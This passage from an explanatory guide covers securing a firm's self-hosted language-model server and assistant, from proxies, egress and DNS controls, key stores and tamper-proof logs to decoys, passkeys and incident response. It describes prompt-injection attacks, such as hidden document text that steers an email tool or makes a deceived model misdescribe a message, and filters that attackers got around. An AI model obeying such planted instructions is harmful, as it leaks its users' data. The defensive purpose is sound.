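An outsider can use an open model server without a password, so the firm needs a reverse proxy in front of it, a program that receives every request, checks the user's login and passes on only requests for functions that users need. With vLLM, the proxy would block the routes that the server's own key leaves open. For Ollama, Cornelißen warns that the sample configuration for nginx, a common proxy, only forwards requests, so the administrator has to add the login. If Ollama runs in a Docker container, the administrator should publish its port only on 127.0.0.1, though Docker versions before 28.0.0 still let machines on the same network segment reach it.

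The administrator should check the result from outside the network, for example through a phone's mobile connection. If the server replies with a list of models, it is open. A missing reply doesn't prove that it is closed, because it may still answer on another port, at an IPv6 address or through a forgotten test tunnel.

The proxy lets the contractor in because they have a valid login, but it can limit how many questions each person asks per hour, which slows down anyone trying to copy the document store. Filters on questions and answers add some protection against known extraction commands, though attackers in the experiments found ways around them.

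### Isolating it and restricting outgoing connections

Isolation means putting the model server on a separate part of the network, where only the proxy can connect to it and it can connect to almost nothing. This prevents an intruder who takes over an engineer's laptop from attacking the server directly, and makes it harder to move from a compromised server to other systems, such as the payroll database.

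Restrictions on outgoing traffic work against every attacker who needs the server to send data out or fetch a malicious program. Microsoft advises blocking all outgoing connections except those to a short list of approved services. It also advises blocking direct connections to IP addresses and unusual ports. In the LiteLLM break-in that Microsoft investigated, the intruder's code tried three download tools in turn, in case one was missing. A firewall that blocks every unknown destination stops all three, while removing one tool would have achieved little.

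The firewall also has to cover the domain name system, which translates names into addresses. An intruder can add a stolen password to the front of a domain name they own and have the model server look it up. The lookup reaches the intruder's name server even if the firewall blocks the web connection. The firm can prevent this by letting the model server look up only approved names.

Blocked and unusual connections are useful warnings. The apparent first probe of the RAGFlow server made it contact an address the attacker supplied, and an alert about that connection would have given an administrator several days to act.

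Even with a firewall on the server, data can leak through an approved service that passes it on, as in EchoLeak. It can also leak through the engineer's browser, unless the chat page displays answers as plain text.

An employee who picks one of Ollama's cloud models from the list may not realise that their question will be sent outside the firm. Cornelißen recommends turning cloud models off with the setting `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1` if the firm needs only local models.

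### Models and updates

The firm should know where each model and program came from. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the agencies advise organisations to ask suppliers for a bill of materials, a list of a product's components. For its language model, the firm would record the publisher, the version and a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. It would keep an approved copy on an internal server and allow the model server to download only from there.

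With that arrangement, an intruder who later takes over the publisher's account cannot change the model the firm already has. A hash does not show that the model was harmless to begin with. The firm can reduce the risk of a harmful model by avoiding file formats that run code, comparing the chat template with the original developer's, and testing new models on an isolated machine without real documents.

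Firms have to balance the danger of updating too slowly against the danger of updating too quickly. Attackers were exploiting one LiteLLM flaw on decoy servers within five days of its disclosure, so even the 14-day deadline in DSIT's survey, which most businesses don't have, would have been too slow. But a firm that installs every new release within minutes could have installed the malicious LiteLLM packages that attackers published in October. A reasonable routine is to block the vulnerable function at the proxy on the day the flaw is announced, check that the new release is the one the developers published, test it briefly and install it within a day or two.

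Other programs can hold back an update, so eSecurity Planet advises operators to upgrade LiteLLM to at least 1.84.0 and check that no application still requires an older version. Version 1.84.0 is now too old as well, because of the December flaw that exposes files on the server. Somebody at the firm has to check security announcements every week, including the developers' own pages, because serious fixes have appeared long before their catalogue entries.

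### Keeping keys out of the process

The intruder in Microsoft's LiteLLM case took the keys from the gateway's environment variables. Any code running inside the gateway can read these variables. In a container, Linux also presents the main program's variables as a file, and the intruder read that file.

A secret store is a separate service that holds the keys and releases one only when a program proves its identity and needs it. The store records each request, so a gateway that suddenly requests every key stands out. An intruder who controls the gateway can still request any key the gateway is allowed to have. The firm can also have a small separate program add the provider's key to each request after it leaves the gateway. The intruder could then misuse the connection while inside the gateway, but could not steal the key and use it later.

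Restricting each key and account reduces the damage from a theft. Microsoft recommends separate keys with spending limits for each team, and a database account that can read only the tables the gateway needs. If a thief takes one team's key, the firm can cancel it without interrupting the other teams, and the spending limit caps the bill.

### Limiting what the assistant can do

Tool limits mainly protect against attackers who plant instructions in documents. In the pump-seal example, the application could let the e-mail tool send messages only to addresses that the engineer typed or that appear in the firm's verified customer directory. A hidden paragraph might still cause the model to try another address, but ordinary software would block the message. Designs such as CaMeL enforce such rules more generally, though they could not complete every kind of task.

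The application should ask the engineer to approve any action that the firm cannot undo. The approval box for a message should show the real recipient and the full text, taken directly from the tool call, because a deceived model could describe the message misleadingly. The firm should reserve approval boxes for cases such as messages that leave the company, so that people still read the boxes. A simpler alternative is to let the assistant write drafts that the engineer sends from their own mail program.

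Refused tool calls are worth monitoring. David C expects attackers to need several attempts before an injection works, so a run of refused calls may reveal an attack early.

### Logs that an intruder cannot read or erase

To investigate an attack, the firm may need the full text of questions, answers and tool calls, and David C suggests considering logs of these. But a thief would want the same logs, so the firm can split them into two parts. One part would record who asked, when, which documents the search returned and where any message went, and security staff could read it every day. The other would hold the full text, which the firm would keep for only a few weeks.

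Public-key encryption can protect the full text even from the server that writes it. The server has only the public key, which can encrypt text but not decrypt it. The private key stays on another machine, and the firm might require two people to use it. Someone who breaks into the server on Friday can therefore read the questions that pass through from then on, but not those stored earlier in the week.

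The server should also send each log entry immediately to a separate machine that lets the server add entries but not delete them. An intruder or a dishonest administrator on the model server then cannot erase the evidence unless they also control the log machine.

### Decoy records

A decoy record is a false document or credential that no employee has a reason to use. The firm could leave a worthless password among the gateway's settings and raise an alarm if anybody tries it. That would catch the kind of intruder Microsoft described, who collects every password they find. The firm could also place false contracts in the vector store and have the application raise an alarm whenever a search returns one, before the attacker uses the information.

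Decoy documents work best against someone who copies a large part of the store. If there are $m$ decoys and the attacker retrieves a share $f$ of the store at random, the chance of retrieving at least one is roughly

$$1-(1-f)^m$$

With 50 decoys, an attacker who takes 10% of the store has a 99.5% chance of setting off the alarm, and one who takes 1% has a 39% chance. An attacker who asks only about one client will probably miss all the decoys, unless one of them concerns that client.

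A decoy such as a false contract could mislead an honest engineer, so the application can raise the alarm and then drop the decoy before the model sees it. An ordinary question can occasionally resemble a decoy, so the firm should expect some false alarms and look for repeated hits from one account before accusing anyone.

### Sign-in that resists phishing

Many forms of two-factor sign-in do not stop a well-made phishing page. The employee types a password and a six-digit code, and the attacker's software enters both on the real site within seconds. DSIT's 47% figure covers any two-factor method, so it includes businesses that use such codes.

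Passkeys and hardware security keys prevent this kind of phishing. When an employee registers, their device creates a pair of keys for the firm's login site and gives the site the public one. At each sign-in, the site sends a random number, and the device signs it with the private key. The browser also gives the device the site's address. If the employee has followed a link to a convincing copy at a slightly different address, the device has no key for it and produces nothing the attacker can use. The employee doesn't need to notice the difference, so the protection works even when a message mentions a real project and a real colleague.

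Passkeys add little security if an attacker can choose "forgotten my key" and sign in with a password and a code instead. Lost keys therefore need a careful replacement procedure, such as an office visit or a video call with a manager who knows the person. Passkeys also don't protect a computer that already has malicious software on it, since the intruder can take over a session after the employee signs in.

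### Confirming payment changes

No sign-in method stops an employee from paying a false invoice. Suppose an attacker has read the correspondence about the client's pumps and writes to the accounts department as the seal supplier, with the correct order number and new bank details. If the attacker controls the supplier's mailbox, the address is genuine too. An employee who replies to ask whether the change is real will get a reassuring answer from the attacker.

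The accounts department should instead telephone the supplier on a number from its existing records, never one from the message. The attacker would then have to control the supplier's telephone as well as its e-mail. Calling out also defeats an attacker who can imitate the supplier's voice, because the attacker does not receive the call. The firm has to protect the recorded number in the same way, or the attacker could send a notice of a new telephone number before sending the false invoice. A second employee should approve the change, and this rule must also apply to requests that seem to come from the managing director.

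DSIT estimates that fraud following a cyber breach or attack affected 3% of UK businesses in a year. The median cost among them was £110, but a tenth lost £12,000 or more. Bank details change rarely enough that the firm can check every change, not just those affecting large payments.

### What one more layer buys

Suppose an outsider wants the full text in the assistant's log. These probabilities are invented. The outsider takes over an employee's account with probability 0.5. From there, they reach the log server with probability 0.4, gain permission to read the log with probability 0.5 and get a copy past the outgoing restrictions with probability 0.4. If each figure holds for an attacker who has completed the steps before it, the chance of success is

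$$0.5\times0.4\times0.5\times0.4=0.04$$

Now the firm encrypts the log and keeps the private key on another machine, which the attacker manages to break into one time in four. The chance falls to

$$0.04\times0.25=0.01$$

One imperfect layer of defence has stopped three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Over 20 independent attempts, it cuts the chance that at least one succeeds from 56% to 18%.

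This calculation treats the layers as separate obstacles. Suppose instead that one administrator password opens the log server, the firewall and the machine with the private key. An intruder in an employee's account has a 10% chance of finding that password, perhaps in an old e-mail, and then every later step succeeds. Otherwise, the intruder has to take the steps one by one as before. With the encrypted log, the chance of success is

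$$0.5\times\big(0.1+0.9\times0.4\times0.5\times0.4\times0.25\big)=0.059$$

The four combinations compare as follows:

| Administrator passwords | Log not encrypted | Log encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each machine | 4% | 1% |
| One password for all | 8.6% | 5.9% |

With the shared password, encryption prevents less than a third of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, instead of three quarters. Even if the firm added ten more layers behind the same password, the attacker would still succeed at least 5% of the time. Giving each machine its own password would help more than encrypting the log and would cost almost nothing.

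Real systems contain unplanned dependences like this, such as the database password among the LiteLLM gateway's other settings. Before paying for another security product, the firm should list which accounts, machines and people could each switch off several of its existing layers. It may well find that one administrator with one laptop could do so.

### Responding to a break-in

If the administrator finds an unknown model on the server or a decoy password in use, the first step is to disconnect the server from the network but leave it switched on, because memory may hold traces that disappear when the power goes off. The administrator then copies the logs, the model list and, if possible, the whole disk as evidence. Deleting the unknown model at this stage would destroy evidence without removing anything else the intruder had installed.

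Next, the firm immediately cancels every key and password that the intruder could have read, working from a computer it knows to be clean. It should enter new keys only into the rebuilt system, because typing them into the altered RAGFlow application would have exposed them to the intruder.

Rebuilding means reinstalling everything from approved copies. The intruders Microsoft investigated left login keys, scheduled tasks and programs that restarted themselves, and marked some files so that ordinary deletion failed. Cornelißen adds that the old configuration should be checked before reuse. The firm also has to verify the assistant's weights and chat template against their recorded hashes, and search the document store for planted text, which the next indexing run would otherwise restore.

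Meanwhile, the firm has to find out whose data the intruder could have seen. The log of retrieved documents makes this much easier because it shows which contracts and tickets passed through the prompts during the break-in. If the documents contain personal data, the 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator is already running, so the firm should call in its data protection officer on the first day. It can send the regulator an incomplete report and add to it later. It may also have to tell the people concerned, and its contracts may require it to tell clients sooner.

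The firm should then warn the people whom an attacker is likely to approach with the stolen facts. It should tell the accounts department and the client that somebody may quote the pump order and ask for a payment to a new account, since a general notice to be careful is of little use. If the intruder may be reading the firm's e-mail, it should give these warnings by telephone.

A firm should work all this out before an emergency. Digital Watch's *AI data risks prompt new global cybersecurity guidance* reports that the NSA and its partners urge organisations to add AI to their incident response plans, but only a quarter of UK businesses have a formal plan. The plan should name who may disconnect the assistant at any hour and list telephone numbers that people can find without using the firm's network.

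### Local or hosted for an organisation with few security staff

The engineering firm may have a team that can do all this. Many organisations do not. In small UK businesses, the person most responsible for cyber security is most often the general office manager, according to DSIT, and very few have anyone in a dedicated IT role looking after it. Such an organisation has to choose between trusting a provider with its data and trusting itself with a server:

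| Task | Own server | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the inference server | the organisation | the provider |
| Watching the model server for intruders | the organisation | the provider |
| Keeping prompts from the provider | no provider involved | depends on the contract |
| Enforcing reading rights in its own retrieval system | the organisation | the organisation |
| Limiting tools | the organisation | mostly the organisation |
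| Checking payment changes | the organisation | the organisation |

Using a hosted service removes the jobs that need constant technical attention. SentinelLABS notes that hosted services have central monitoring and access controls, which self-hosted servers lack. A small organisation may not notice strangers using its own server. Sysdig points out that an exposed local server has no quota and produces no invoice, whereas a stolen key for a hosted service at least produces a bill that somebody may question.

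But prompt injection and careless permissions pose much the same risks with either kind of model, so a small organisation that chooses a hosted service still has to control its documents and tools. It also depends on the provider to detect attacks on the provider's own servers.

If an organisation has nobody who can install urgent updates within a few days and investigate alarms, a hosted service that stores no prompts is probably safer for most of its data than running its own server. The provider can still see prompts while processing them, but an unpatched server may expose them to anyone. This changes if a law or contract forbids sending the data out, or if the organisation counts the provider or its government among the attackers it fears.

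An organisation with a small amount of very sensitive material can avoid the expense of a shared server by running a model on one encrypted computer with no network connection, no tools and no permanent document store. The two or three people who need the model work at that computer, which is less convenient and probably gives them somewhat worse answers. The remaining risks are mostly a tampered model or file, or somebody who can get into the room. Alternatively, the organisation can pay an outside company to run a private server. 64% of small UK businesses already pay an outside company for some of their cyber security. That company's administrators can read the prompts, however, so the organisation again has to trust an outsider.
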